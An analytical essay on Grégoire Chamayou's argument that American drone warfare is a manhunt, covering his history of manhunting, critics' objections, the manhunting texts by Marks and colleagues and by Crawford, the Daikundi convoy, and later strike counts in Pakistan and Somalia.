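# Grégoire Chamayou on manhunting as the model of drone warfare

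## Chamayou and his history of manhunting

Grégoire Chamayou is a French philosopher who argues that American drone warfare is a kind of hunting. An armed drone is a reusable aircraft that carries weapons and is flown from a distance, with no crew on board. The United States has used armed drones in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia for targeted killing, which is a state's planned killing of selected people who are not in its custody. In 2010 Chamayou published a history of manhunts, from ancient Sparta to police checks in present-day France. His later argument about drones takes its vocabulary and much of its moral force from that history.

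Chamayou is a researcher at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and runs Zones, a publishing imprint for books on protest and counter-culture. He also translated *On War*, by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, into French, according to *Grégoire Chamayou*, a profile by Walls and Bridges, a programme of public debates in New York. Clausewitz described war as a duel in which each opponent tries to overcome the other, and Chamayou later contrasted this with the hunt.

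Aarons (2013), in *Cartographies of Capture*, an overview of Chamayou's writing, traces the theme of manhunting to *Les Corps vils* (2008), a history of medical experiments on human beings. In that book Chamayou asked which people doctors had experimented on (prisoners, orphans, slaves, the colonised) and how they had obtained them, and he concluded that such experiments presuppose a certain kind of manhunt. He published *Les chasses à l'homme* in 2010, and Princeton University Press published the English version, *Manhunts*, in 2012. By 2011 he had begun to apply this history to modern war. His short essay "The Enemy as Prey" came out on 2 February 2011. An article in the newspaper *Libération* followed on 3 May, the day after American commandos killed Osama bin Laden; Jeangène Vilmer (2014), in *An Ideology of the Drone*, quotes its claim that "imperial war became hunting down criminals".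 That autumn the British journal *Radical Philosophy* published "The manhunt doctrine", with a note that a book on drones would appear in 2012. The book, *Théorie du drone*, came out in 2013. The English translation, *A Theory of the Drone*, followed in 2015, when Chamayou also wrote for the American magazine *The Nation* on how drones had turned American wars into manhunts.

### Pursuit, expulsion and the theory of the prey

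In *Manhunts*, Chamayou claims that domination presupposes a kind of manhunt. A master can command a slave only after someone has caught the slave, and because slaves run away, someone has to keep catching them. Chamayou calls such power cynegetic, from the Greek word for hunting. He uses "manhunt" literally, to mean tracking, capturing or killing people in the forms of a hunt. In *Predatory Power*, a long review of the French edition, Bérard (2011) sees this literal use as the book's strength.

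Chamayou draws on the two meanings of the French verb *chasser*, to hunt and to drive out, to distinguish hunts that pursue from hunts that expel. He thinks expulsion often comes first. A community that banishes a man withdraws the protection of its law from him. Anyone may then track him down and kill him without committing a crime, and the hunters can tell themselves that he was already outside the community.

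Banishing people and hunting them both need justification, so every manhunt comes with what Chamayou calls a theory of the prey, an account of why some people may be hunted and others may not. The grounds change from age to age and have included birth, heresy, race and lack of papers, but he finds the same contradiction each time, which is that the hunter recognises the humanity of his prey and denies it in practice. In his opening example, Louis XI of France is supposed to have released a convict wearing the hide of a freshly killed stag in the grounds of the château of Amboise, and watched his hounds tear the man to pieces. The hide is a crude theory of the prey, since it makes a man into game for as long as the chase lasts. Yet everyone present knew he was a man, and the king's pleasure depended on their knowing it. Chamayou borrows an axiom from Balzac, who thought hunting men superior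 to other hunting by the whole distance between humans and animals. The hunter needs that distance for the catch to be a triumph, but he also has to erase it by hunting a person as an animal.

In a manhunt, hunter and prey are both human, so their roles are not fixed by nature. A fox will never hunt the hounds, but hunted people can band together and become hunters. For Chamayou, this makes any history of a power also a history of the struggles to overthrow it.

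His chapter on Hegel explains why the reversal is still so hard to bring about. In Hegel's account of master and slave, two equal minds fight for recognition, and the one who prefers life to freedom becomes the other's slave. Chamayou replies that slavery did not begin that way, because the raider and his captive never met as equals. The masters constructed the choice between submission and death, and only the captive had to face it, while the master seldom confronted his prey in person. The slave hunt lacks reciprocity, the condition that each side in a fight can attack the other and is exposed to attack. Bérard thinks this chapter stands out from the rest of the book. It also matters most for drones, since it describes a power to endanger others without being in danger oneself.

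In Chamayou's view, such a power still invites the reversal, though by other means. At the end of his 2011 essay *The manhunt doctrine*, he takes up an image from Michael Walzer, the American just war theorist. To defend first strikes between states, Walzer compared a threatened state to a man in the Wild West whose enemy has announced that he will kill him, and who may surely surprise his hunter if he can. Chamayou suggests that people living under American drones might conclude that they too may strike first.

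### From the helots to the war on terror

Chamayou's oldest case is Greek slavery. On his reading, the Greeks thought that a master stood above a slave roughly as a human stands above an animal, though they did not think slaves were animals. They therefore classed some people as made for domination. Anyone who refused this classification gave evidence against it, so the Greeks enforced it by hunting those who refused. In Sparta, young citizens hunted and murdered helots, the population the city held in bondage, as a rite of initiation. Chamayou calls this "ontological police", meaning violence intended to remind a group of people what kind of being they are supposed to be.

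The Greek hunts supplied masters with slaves and kept those slaves in their place, but nobody saw the hunts as a model of government. Chamayou finds that model in the biblical Nimrod, the hunter who became the first king of Babylon by capturing his own subjects. He contrasts Nimrod with Abraham, the shepherd who cares for each member of his flock. The philosopher Michel Foucault had already based an account of Western government on the shepherd, but Aarons notes that Foucault never clearly worked out the shepherd's opposite, a gap that Chamayou fills.

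The shepherd also hunts. He drives out diseased sheep to protect the flock from infection, and the church treated heretics the same way. Once expelled, a heretic or outlaw counted as a wolf, and anyone was allowed to kill him. As Bérard explains the argument, this was partly an admission of weakness, because rulers were authorizing everyone else to kill men they could not reach themselves. To find heretics, the Inquisition kept files and watched people on a new scale. Aarons sees this combination of archive and hunt as a distant predecessor of the war on terror.

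To justify the conquest of the Americas, Europeans had to extend the theory of the prey. Aristotle's doctrine that some people are slaves by nature was hard to reconcile with the Christian teaching that humanity is one, and the church's methods of proscription had to be adapted to a war across an ocean. The pirate, however, was already an international outlaw. Cicero had called him "the common enemy of all", someone with whom no one could negotiate and to whom no one owed anything. Drawing on "The Enemy as Prey", Aarons shows how apologists of conquest extended the pirate's status to entire peoples. They argued that God had made man in his own image, that the customs of the Indians disfigured that image, and that nations so disfigured had no claim to sovereignty. Francis Bacon wrote, "Deface the image, and you divest the right". Europeans had previously hunted banished individuals, but now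 they could wage war, in the form of a hunt, on nations that had never belonged to the community that was expelling them.

The Atlantic slave trade added a different kind of justification, as naturalists ranked the races the way they ranked species. Chamayou calls this the "zoologization of social relations". African intermediaries soon took over the raiding, which allowed Europeans to blame Africans for the enslavement of Africans. Chamayou also argues that slaves are not responsible for having been enslaved just because the task of winning their freedom falls to them.

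Within Europe, the state took over the hunt. Authorities confined the local poor and expelled the foreign poor, and the police acquired a monopoly of legitimate pursuit. Chamayou interprets this as a means of driving people into wage labour. Further chapters cover lynching, mob attacks on immigrant workers, the persecution of Jews and round-ups of undocumented migrants. In his account, the hunt for migrants keeps them afraid, which employers profit from, and does not aim to remove them all.

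None of the twelve chapters is about terrorists. Chamayou connected manhunting to them in his 2011 essays, through comparisons with the pirate and the policeman. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, had asked in 2002 how to organise his department for manhunts, and in February 2003 President George W. Bush spoke of a war that required "an international manhunt". Within their own borders, states ordinarily leave manhunts to the police. Chamayou argues that to carry them out across the world, the United States claims a right of pursuit, where older empires claimed a right of conquest. He compares it to a rule of English common law that let people chase badgers and foxes over another man's land, because killing these animals benefited the public. A full right to pursue human beings this way would require reviving the old category of common enemies of humanity, which contemporary law does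 not allow. The conquerors of America had widened that category from individual pirates to whole nations. In Chamayou's account, it narrowed again after 2001 to outlaw regimes, their leaders, and individuals hunted one at a time, wherever they are.

Neocleous, among others, traces a similar history. In *Manhunting and the Right of Hot Pursuit*, he follows the hunt from vagabonds, beggars, blacks and Indians to criminals and terrorists, and holds that war and police worked together throughout. This lends Chamayou's account some support, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because Neocleous too treats the manhunt as a foundation of capitalist order.

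### What the ancestry proves

Reviewers liked the book but questioned its scope. Bérard admires the range of material and how patiently Chamayou takes apart one justification after another. Elden (2015), in *Chamayou's Manhunts*, calls the analysis striking and original but "suggestive rather than comprehensive". Bérard's more serious complaint is that Chamayou makes the word "hunting" cover too much. In Nimrod's kingdom, hunting is how the king rules. Under slavery, it is the origin of the master's power, and it returns whenever slaves escape. A modern state hunts at its margins, among offenders, foreigners and the poor. Chamayou sometimes treats the manhunt as one technique of power among others and sometimes as the original and still fundamental form of domination. Bérard adds that when Chamayou describes the whole capitalist economy as predatory, the idea hardly differs from exploitation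 and leaves out forms of domination that don't involve seizing anyone's body, such as domination through schooling or ideology.

This seems right, and it damages the general thesis of *Manhunts* far more than the argument about drones. One can call drone warfare a hunt without deciding whether all domination rests on predation. It is enough that states sometimes hunt people and that the practice has recognisable features.

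Aarons regrets that Chamayou mentions the great witch hunts only in passing, in connection with the Inquisition, and concentrates on heresy. Aarons contrasts this with the work of the feminist historian Silvia Federici, who argues in *Caliban and the Witch* (2004) that the witch hunt was a war on women. In her account, it broke women's control over reproduction and their standing as healers, and put their labour at the disposal of the state and the economy, much as enclosure had done with common land. If she is right, the witch hunts belong beside Chamayou's chapter on the hunting of the poor. They fit his thesis well enough, but in a history of how societies decide whom to hunt, he says little about sex, one of the plainest dividing lines.

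A genealogist's choice of which precursors to include therefore affects the verdict. *Théorie du drone* contains another genealogy, which starts from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's bargain of obedience in return for protection. War strains this bargain because the state asks its subjects to die for it, and drones appear to offer a way to remove that strain. The essay *Deadly Force* defends this part of the book as indispensable to Chamayou's argument, but criticizes him for writing as though the state's violence began with war, when Hobbes had already given the sovereign a right to kill his own subjects in peacetime.

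A history of manhunting can show that targeted killing has precursors, and that some of its habits of thought, such as the idea of an enemy to whom nobody owes anything, once served to excuse atrocities. But even a complete history would not show that targeted killing shares the injustice of its precursors. Detectives who pursue murderers descend from the constables who hunted vagabonds, yet few people would release a murderer for that reason. Chamayou in effect concedes the point when he contrasts American strikes with the manhunts of international criminal justice, in which the pursuers may use lethal force only in legitimate defence and may not kill a suspect on sight.

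The injustice must therefore lie in something more specific than hunting, most obviously in the theory of who counts as prey. Helots were considered prey because of their birth, and Indians because of their customs. Defenders of targeted killing can say that a terrorist is targeted for what he does, which would distinguish it from these earlier hunts. Chamayou answers that the strikes follow the logic of what lawyers call a measure of safety, which depends on how dangerous a person seems likely to be, rather than the logic of punishment for deeds. They therefore base an irrevocable act on a probability. His answer is most persuasive for signature strikes, in which the attackers do not know who their targets are and choose them because their behaviour resembles that of militants.

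## The argument that drone warfare is a hunt and not a duel

Chamayou has another argument against drones, which does not depend on the history of manhunting. It concerns what each side in a drone war can do to the other. He sketched it in his 2011 essay and developed it in *Théorie du drone*, which appeared in Spanish as *Teoría del dron* (2016). In the book he follows the philosopher Simone Weil, who advised studying the means of a war before its ends. The argument has six steps.

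### From the duel to the hunt

1. Both fighters in a duel must engage in order to win. In a manhunt only the pursuer must engage, and the fugitive wins by getting away. Chamayou takes this contrast from American military writers on manhunting.

| | Duel | Manhunt |
|---|---|---|
| How one side wins | By engaging the opponent and defeating him | By engaging the fugitive and capturing him |
| How the other side wins | By engaging the opponent and defeating him | By evading the pursuer |
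| If they never meet | Nobody wins | The fugitive wins |

A conventional army can fail in a hunt without losing a battle. In 1916 General John J. Pershing led a large force into Mexico to capture the revolutionary Pancho Villa, but failed. American strategists cite the expedition as a warning and recommend small, flexible units instead.

2. Since the fugitive hides, the main task is to find him. Chamayou, in *How Drones Turned American Wars Into Manhunts and Humans Into Prey*, an adaptation of two chapters of the book, describes how analysts combine aerial video, intercepted signals and maps. They treat the enemy as a node in several social networks, where an older kind of intelligence would have looked for his place in a chain of command. His friends and relatives lead them to his hideout, and they expect the loss of a well-chosen node to cripple the whole network. Drones suit this work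 because crews working in shifts can watch a place day and night. With enough recorded video, analysts could also run events backwards and follow a car bomb to the place it came from. Chamayou (2015), in *Theorizing the Drone*, calls the result a map of a person's life, as if someone had laid Facebook, Google Maps and an Outlook calendar over one another. Analysts who know a man's habits can predict where he will be, and they can treat any break in those habits as suspicious. Some of this was still an ambition when Chamayou wrote. He cites a military report that found the new wide-area cameras too coarse to follow people reliably.

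3. A fugitive can also hide behind a border, where pursuers ordinarily have to stop. The hunter therefore claims the right of pursuit that Chamayou compares to the old rule on foxes and badgers. The huntsman did not acquire the land he crossed, but its owner could not make it a refuge for the fox. Chamayou (2015), in *The Kill Box*, another chapter of the English edition, argues that the United States treats other countries' sovereignty in much the same way. It respects their borders if they join the hunt. "Failed" states cannot and "rogue" states will not, so the hunter enters, and with drones it can do so without occupying any ground. The comparison breaks down at one point, however. English law could appeal to the interest of a public to which both huntsman and landowner belonged, and no comparable authority has given one state leave to cross the borders of the rest.

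4. Combat takes place where two forces meet, but a hunt goes wherever the prey goes. The hunted man thus carries a small combat zone around with him, which Chamayou calls a halo. The zone shrinks to a single body, and because that body may turn up in any country, the whole world becomes a possible battlefield. Precision helps to justify this expansion: if a missile can hit one man and spare his neighbours, its owners can argue that they may fire it anywhere. Chamayou finds a model for such a zone in the "kill box", a block of space that American commanders open, activate, freeze and close on a screen. While it is open, aircraft may attack targets inside it without further coordination. Commanders devised these boxes for battlefields, and it is Chamayou who imagines them opening around a suspect in a country at peace. But others had the same worry. In 2010 Human Rights Watch asked President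 Barack Obama whether his "global battlefield" included an apartment in Paris or a bus station in Iowa City.

5. The hunter kills to prevent future attacks, so he goes by estimated danger, as in a measure of safety. A pattern of behaviour is poor evidence for such an estimate, since different activities can produce the same pattern. Chamayou compares the analyst to someone who sees the shadow of a large dog and cannot tell whether a dog or a pair of hands is casting it. More observations of the same kind do not settle the matter. A thousand phone calls show that two people are in contact, but they do not show whether one is the other's accomplice or his cousin.

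6. Hunters use beaters and hounds so that they need not face the quarry themselves. Chamayou regards the drone as the flying, mechanical heir of the dog of war. Long-range weapons had already put distance between the weapon and its target, and the drone adds thousands of kilometres between the weapon and the person who fires it. He compares its operator with a kamikaze. The kamikaze is certain to die in his attack, an ordinary soldier may die in his, and the drone operator cannot. At this limit, according to *Théorie du drone*, war passes from being asymmetrical to being "absolutely unilateral".

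Chamayou illustrates hunting at a distance with Live-Shot, a website that John Lockwood set up in Texas in 2004. Subscribers at home could use a camera and a remote-controlled gun to shoot live animals on a ranch. Lockwood said he wanted to help disabled hunters, but the National Rifle Association joined the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in opposing him, and a Houston police officer said, "It's not hunting. It's killing." After online hunting became illegal, Lockwood proposed cardboard targets of Osama bin Laden, but his customers had lost interest. Chamayou points out that the same people did not object to the remote-controlled hunting of human beings, which was then beginning to spread. The geographer Derek Gregory revisited the controversy in *Theory of the drone 2*, on the blog Geographical Imaginations. He found critics who feared that people would next kill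 each other over the internet, but none who mentioned that American Predator drones were already killing people by remote control.

Live-Shot is a slightly awkward example for Chamayou. The hunters disowned it because the customer was never physically with the animal, and by that standard a drone strike is not hunting either. He seems half aware of this, since he also calls drone warfare a campaign of slaughter. The search for a target resembles a hunt, but the strike itself, against someone who cannot hit back, is closer to what the police officer had in mind.

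### Three kinds of reciprocity

Chamayou attributes all the confusion that drones cause in our ideas of war to the elimination of reciprocity. But he uses "reciprocity" to mean several things. Both enemies may seek combat, both may risk death, and both may have the right to kill without being murderers. A duel has all three features, which makes it easy to forget that they can occur separately.

The first three steps of the argument require only that one side does not want to fight, so they hold even when the pursuer is in danger. Villa's men could have shot Pershing's soldiers, and bin Laden's companions could have shot the commandos who came for him, but both expeditions were manhunts. Risk to the pursuer matters only in the sixth step, and an attacker can eliminate risk without hunting anyone. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO bombed from a distance and announced that it would send no ground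 troops, but it was not pursuing particular fugitives.

The equal right to kill matters most in the fourth and fifth steps. The fourth step builds on the earlier ones, since a combat zone can follow a man only if someone is following him, but it adds the legal claim that the hunter keeps a soldier's licence to kill in countries at peace. The fifth step does not follow from the others, because police also hunt people, usually for something that has already happened. Preventive killing is also not always a crime, since a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier who has never fired a shot, simply because he is dangerous. If this is acceptable in war because the enemy has the same right, the fifth step is damning only where the hunted man lacks that right.

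Chamayou connects the right to kill with risk by drawing on the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who thought that enemies in war, like duellists, tacitly agree not to treat each other's killings as crimes. *The Drone Penal Colony* (Wills, 2018) quotes the English translation, in which soldiers may kill without crime "because that right is granted mutually". Each soldier accepts that his enemy may kill him with impunity because he expects the same exemption for himself. But a man under a drone has nobody within reach to kill, so he cannot exercise his right. Chamayou concludes that the other side's right then loses its foundation, and that war turns into execution.

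Chamayou finds support in an old dispute about poison. The jurist Hugo Grotius held that natural law allowed poisoning an enemy who deserved death, but that the custom of nations forbade it, since poison takes away the victim's freedom to defend himself. A later historian of law went further and declared that any means of killing is unlawful if it removes the possibility of defence. Chamayou admits that princes had a more selfish motive for banning poison, as they were its most likely victims. He asks for a right not to lose every chance of combat in advance, which is a weaker demand than equal weapons for both sides.

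The step in Chamayou's argument most open to objection is the inference that killing in war becomes murder when the enemy cannot use its own right to kill. A garrison that has run out of ammunition cannot use that right, yet nobody thinks the besiegers become murderers if they keep firing before it surrenders. Chamayou could reply that the garrison had a chance to fight and lost it, while the drone rules out any chance from the start. But his argument would then depend on the weapon's design, and it would also apply to other weapons whose users the enemy cannot reach. Defenders of drones such as the philosopher Bradley Strawser avoid the difficulty by denying that both sides have an equal right to kill. They hold that only those who fight for a just cause have this right. Chamayou thinks this does not settle the dispute, because each side will claim that its own cause is just.

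### What he expects to follow

Armies have traditionally honoured the readiness to die, and by that standard killing without risk is cowardice. According to Chamayou, the harshest early criticism of drones came from Air Force pilots. *Theory of the drone 8*, also on Geographical Imaginations, identifies two of them, the F-16 pilots Chris Kurek and Rob Raymond, who perform a song celebrating the loss of a Predator. In September 2012 the Pentagon was considering medals for drone operators, which raised the question of how they had been brave. One colonel answered that valour meant doing the right thing for the right reasons. Another said that it took courage to kill a man while watching him die in colour. Chamayou thinks these answers redefine courage as a willingness to do dirty work. He does not mourn the old ideal of readiness to die, which he thinks served to make slaughter look glorious.

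Some defenders of drone operators argued that they too face risk, because the work can wound them psychologically. In reply, Chamayou cites Hugo Ortega, a military psychologist who tested operators and diagnosed no pilot with post-traumatic stress disorder. The operators complained mainly about shift work and changing schedules. Chamayou adds that the definition of the disorder required a person to have been exposed to danger or to have witnessed harm, so it did not properly cover people whose distress comes from having killed. He therefore leaves open whether killing at a distance damages those who do it.

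Chamayou also applies the comparison with hunting to the decision to go to war, drawing on Immanuel Kant. Kant thought that a ruler who risks nothing himself can go to war as lightly as he goes hunting, whereas citizens who must do the fighting and paying will hesitate. In Chamayou's reading, the state must obtain citizens' consent because it exposes them to death. Drones remove that danger and with it much of the citizens' claim to be heard.

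Chamayou draws on J. A. Hobson, an English critic of imperialism, who observed in 1902 that Britain could spare its own population by having colonial troops fight for the empire. Hobson predicted that wars would become more frequent and more barbarous as fewer English lives were at stake. Chamayou calls the result "democratic militarism" and expects machines to have the same effect as the colonial troops. They make war less politically risky and less expensive, and their reputation for precision makes it look more respectable. He bases this prediction on incentives and does not support it with a count of wars before and after drones. He also concedes that people oppose wars for reasons other than fear for their own side's lives, so his argument shows at most that one restraint on war has weakened.

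Chamayou expects the hunter to lose the population's support in the countries where drones strike. He relies on David Kilcullen, a former adviser to General David Petraeus in Iraq, who with Andrew Exum called in 2009 for a moratorium on drone strikes in Pakistan. They argued that the strikes drove civilians towards extremist groups, and that technology was replacing strategy. Kilcullen's school of counterinsurgency tries to win people away from the rebels, which requires people on the ground, whereas a manhunt only removes individuals. Chamayou quotes the Pakistani Taliban leader Baitullah Mehsud, who said that three months of recruiting had brought him 10 to 15 men and a single American attack 150. Mehsud had reason to boast, so his figures are weak evidence, but it is plausible that strikes help the Taliban recruit, and the American army warned of this effect in its own manual.

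An air force might reply that it can kill recruits as fast as they join. Chamayou takes this to be the real logic of the programme. He thinks the hunter cannot lose such a war but can never win or end it, because each round of killing helps to produce the next targets.

The hunter's safety leads to retaliation against civilians, because an enemy who cannot reach soldiers will look for someone he can reach. Chamayou cites an American soldier who warned that armouring the troops against every threat shifts the risk onto civilians. A state that makes its soldiers untouchable thus tends to reverse their traditional role, which is to face danger so that civilians do not have to. No border is tight enough to prevent such attacks, and amateurs were already building drones at home for a few hundred dollars. One Russian researcher thought these drones could carry bombs into places that a suicide bomber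 could not enter.

Chamayou separately asks whether the hunted would be entitled to strike back, using Walzer's image of the hunted man who may surprise his hunter. Supporters of drone strikes extend this right of anticipatory self-defence to attacks on terrorists, treating the United States as the hunted man. Chamayou reverses the roles because the American government has itself announced an international manhunt, and the people who live under its Predator drones know that a strike may come at any time. If an announced threat entitles its target to act first, these people fit Walzer's description at least as well as the United States does.

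This is hard to resist as an appeal to consistency. Anyone who wants to reserve the right for the United States must add a condition that Walzer's image lacks, for example that the hunted man has not provoked the hunt by planning murders. That condition might exclude a Taliban commander, but not the villagers around him. The right is narrow, however, because Walzer lets the man surprise his hunter and says nothing of the hunter's family or neighbours. Yet Chamayou expects reprisals to fall on civilians because the hunter is out of reach. The reversed image might justify an attack on the Nevada base from which operators fly the drones, but not a bomb in an American stadium.

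## Does the description fit American targeted killing?

Chamayou claims that the American government itself came to organise its war as a hunt. Bush's talk of an "international manhunt" had sounded like a cowboy's slogan, but Chamayou writes that by 2011 it had become "a state doctrine with its experts, plans and weapons". His evidence is mainly remarks by Bush and Rumsfeld and two texts by military men.

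### The doctrine and its texts

Bush made his remark on 14 February 2003, in a speech at the FBI about a new centre for intelligence on terrorist threats. The year before, Rumsfeld had asked his question about organising for manhunts and added that his department was "obviously not well organized at the present time". Chamayou cites the journalist Seymour Hersh, who reported that some senior officers complained that Rumsfeld's plans would turn the most elite troops into assassins.

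In *Manhunting*, their master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, Marks, Meer and Nilson (2005) tried to supply the missing organisation. They were two army majors and an air force captain, and their aim was to capture people. They studied how police, marshals and bounty hunters find fugitives, and borrowed from deer hunters, who may wait beside a path, follow tracks, drive the animal towards other hunters, lure it or trap it.

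Marks and colleagues' main warning from history was the failed hunt for Pancho Villa. Pershing began with 4,800 men, later added about 12,000 more, and searched 94,000 square miles. His troops killed 135 of Villa's followers, wounded 85 and captured 19. The most successful engagement began when Pershing's aide, Lieutenant George S. Patton, went out to buy supplies. With ten men and three vehicles, he blocked the exits of a ranch, knocked on the door, and shot one of Villa's generals who was trying to escape on horseback. Marks and colleagues call the expedition a rare case and "not a military norm", and say the army drew no procedure or doctrine from it.

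Later hunts had mixed results. In six years, American troops directly arrested only five of the people indicted for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. In Iraq they caught 44 of the 55 most wanted, which Marks and colleagues attribute largely to the occupying army's control of the ground and ability to block escape routes. Drones seemed to offer a way to hunt without controlling the ground, but the three officers distrusted such technology. In 2003 a Philippine brigade with American surveillance searched for the rebel leader Khadaffy Janjalani for five months in an area ten kilometres by six and failed to catch him. Nilson, the American liaison officer there, thought the planners had relied too much on technical intelligence and had not understood how a fugitive behaves.

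The other text is *Manhunting*, a report for the Joint Special Operations University by George Crawford, a retired air force lieutenant colonel who worked for a private consultancy. Crawford (2009) defines manhunting as concentrating national power to "find, influence, capture, or when necessary kill" an individual in order to disrupt a network. In his essay, Chamayou presents Crawford as proposing to make manhunting "a foundation of U.S. national strategy". The phrase comes from Kenneth Poole's foreword, as Chamayou's note acknowledges, and Poole was lukewarm. He thought the main effort should have been helping allied governments to defend themselves, and that the United States already had about the right organisations for direct action.

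Parts of Crawford's own report also fit poorly with Chamayou's argument. The report carries a disclaimer that its views are the author's and not the government's, and the thesis has a similar one. Crawford repeats the three officers' complaint that no manhunting doctrine exists. He gives technology "only a supporting role" and calls Predators and their missiles merely the investigative and lethal arms of an organisation made up of people. He suggests that perhaps the most important lesson is that manhunters can use non-lethal means, such as financial sanctions or the bloodless rescue of Ingrid Betancourt from Colombian rebels in 2008. His idea of restraint is rather broad, however, since he also counts the CIA's removal of the Guatemalan government in 1954 as a cheap and successful "influence" effort.

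Other passages in Crawford are closer to the mixture of war and policing that Chamayou describes. Crawford observed that manhunts had multiplied at a "near-exponential rate" over two decades, although nobody had written a doctrine for them. He wanted to extend them to drug traffickers, pirates, computer hackers and corporations with interests hostile to those of the United States. He also recommended judging mistaken killings as American courts judge police shootings, without hindsight. Israel's Supreme Court had been stricter and required an independent investigation after every targeted killing.

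Derek Gregory, on Geographical Imaginations, suspects that Crawford's proposals influenced operations indirectly at best. He points out that the Pentagon uses "doctrine" to mean authoritative principles that guide what forces do, and neither a master's thesis nor a consultant's report can establish these. He thinks Chamayou uses the word more broadly, for the techniques, language and ways of seeing that give such operations their authority. These texts count against Chamayou if "doctrine" has the Pentagon's meaning. He may be right in the broader sense, but he has to show it from what American forces did.

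Chamayou takes his contrast between duel and manhunt from a passage that says the pursuer "must confront to win, whereas the fugitive must evade to win". His essay credits the thesis, while the book excerpt in *The Nation* credits Crawford. The essay is right, because the passage appears word for word on page 19 of the thesis. Crawford's report restates the contrast and credits the three officers. The thesis is a study of how to catch people alive, and its pursuer wants to "engage and capture the target", but Chamayou uses the passage to define a war of killing.

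### From a known man to a pattern

The closest thing to a working doctrine in Crawford's report is a procedure that special operations forces were already using, called find, fix, finish, exploit and analyze. Analysts find a target through long surveillance and intercepted signals, and fix him in a particular place. Troops finish the operation by capturing or killing him, then exploit the site by questioning the people they have caught and collecting documents. Analysts study this material for leads to further targets, and the cycle starts again. Crawford notes that one raid can produce several leads, until commanders have more opportunities than they can pursue.

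This cycle is recognisably a hunt, in which each operation helps find the next target. But a drone is poorly suited to the fourth stage, because a missile leaves nobody to question and no soldier is there to collect documents. According to Jeangène Vilmer, the American government sent commandos after bin Laden partly for this reason. They brought back more than 6,000 documents, and could also confirm that he was dead and remove the body. The model operation for this cycle is therefore a raid, with a drone providing surveillance.

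Signature strikes are carried out without knowing who the target is. Jeangène Vilmer, who is otherwise hostile to the book, calls Chamayou's arguments against them excellent. He describes how the CIA in Pakistan went from attacking important leaders to attacking any group whose behaviour looked suspicious. On 14 January 2010 it attacked 17 men because they had been training, doing push-ups and running. On 23 March it attacked a man who had twice met other men in his car and had changed cars three times.

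Marks and colleagues allowed for hunts in which the pursuers do not yet know whom they are after, but their method requires investigators to identify a suspect before anyone seizes him. A signature strike skips that stage. It is less like a police search than like a deer hunter waiting by a path and shooting whichever deer comes along. Chamayou's description therefore fits signature strikes better than it fits the pursuit of bin Laden, which was a search for a particular person.

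### The Daikundi convoy

*Théorie du drone* opens with an attack in which the watchers also had to guess who people were from what they did. The book reproduces the recorded conversation of a Predator crew who followed three vehicles through the Afghan province of Daikundi before dawn in February 2010. The pilot and his sensor operator, sitting at Creech air base in Nevada, were trying to decide whether a warm patch on the screen was a rifle, and the pilot said he had been hoping to spot a weapon.

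An analyst reported at least one child near a vehicle. The operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that people were quick to mention children but not guns. When the coordinator later reported an adolescent, the operator replied that adolescents can fight. The passengers stopped to pray, and the coordinator took this as a sign that they were up to something. By the time of the attack, the pilot was describing the party as about 21 men of fighting age with about three rifles.

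The Predator had only one missile left for three vehicles, so two crewed Kiowa helicopters fired first, and the drone was to finish off the survivors. The passengers did not run. Some seemed to be surrendering, and the drone's crew gradually made out women and children. The operator said he would not be comfortable firing at these people, and the conversation ends without the drone having fired.

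The incident is an odd opening for a theory of the drone. The unseen watching and the guesswork about behaviour fit Chamayou's argument, but the men who fired were in the air over Afghanistan, where someone could shoot back. A commander of ground forces gave the permission, and American troops were fighting a war in the country, so nobody needed a right of pursuit to enter it. The crew was also not looking for a particular fugitive. The drone contributed more than three hours of video, which the crew used largely to confirm what they already believed.

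### The record since 2013

When Chamayou wrote, most of the strikes outside war zones were in Pakistan. *Théorie du drone* gives estimates of 2,640 to 3,474 people killed there between 2004 and 2012, and an average of one CIA strike every four days. That average roughly matches 2010 to 2012 as a whole, but the campaign was already shrinking, and by 2012 the average interval between strikes was more than a week.

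The centre of the campaign later moved to Somalia. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) follows the official count of US Africa Command, the headquarters responsible for most of the continent. The news site Common Dreams repeats DeCamp's totals for earlier presidents.

| Country and period | American strikes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 2010 | 122 | Jeangène Vilmer |
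| Pakistan, 2011 | 73 | Jeangène Vilmer |
| Pakistan, 2012 | 48 | Jeangène Vilmer |
| Somalia, Obama's eight years | 48 | Common Dreams |
| Somalia, 2019 | 63 | DeCamp |
| Somalia, Biden's four years | 51 | Common Dreams |
| Somalia, 2025 | at least 124 | DeCamp |
| Somalia, 2026 to 1 December | at least 104 | DeCamp |

Other counts differ a little. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) gives 48 strikes under Biden. New America's *A Guide to Trump’s Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026) counts 126 operations and nearly 200 militants killed in 2025. Deaths are harder to establish than strikes because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025. Common Dreams reported that year that the monitoring group Airwars estimated American forces had killed between 92 and 167 civilians in Somalia since 2007.

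Many of these strikes were not manhunts. New America's *The Three Kinds of Declared U.S. Strikes in Somalia in 2023* (2024) examines the 19 operations that the American government acknowledged in 2023. Three were aimed at leaders of al-Shabaab, the Somali branch of al-Qaeda, or of the local Islamic State. Two responded to large attacks on military bases. The remaining 14 defended allied forces in other fighting, often while Somali troops were on the offensive. The deadliest strike killed about 30 of the more than 100 al-Shabaab fighters who had stormed a Somali army base at Galcad, perhaps with the help of troops on the ground. This was a battle rather than a manhunt, although the Americans left the danger to Somali soldiers, much as Hobson's Britain left it to colonial troops.

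The attacks on leaders do look like hunts. In 2022 Biden gave the Pentagon standing permission to target about a dozen suspected al-Shabaab leaders, and in December 2023 an airstrike killed Moalim Ayman, a commander whom Somali officials held responsible for attacks in Kenya. But it was a raid, not an airstrike, that killed the Islamic State leader Bilal al-Sudani in January 2023. New America finds that named leaders make up only about 2% of reported deaths in the Somali campaign.

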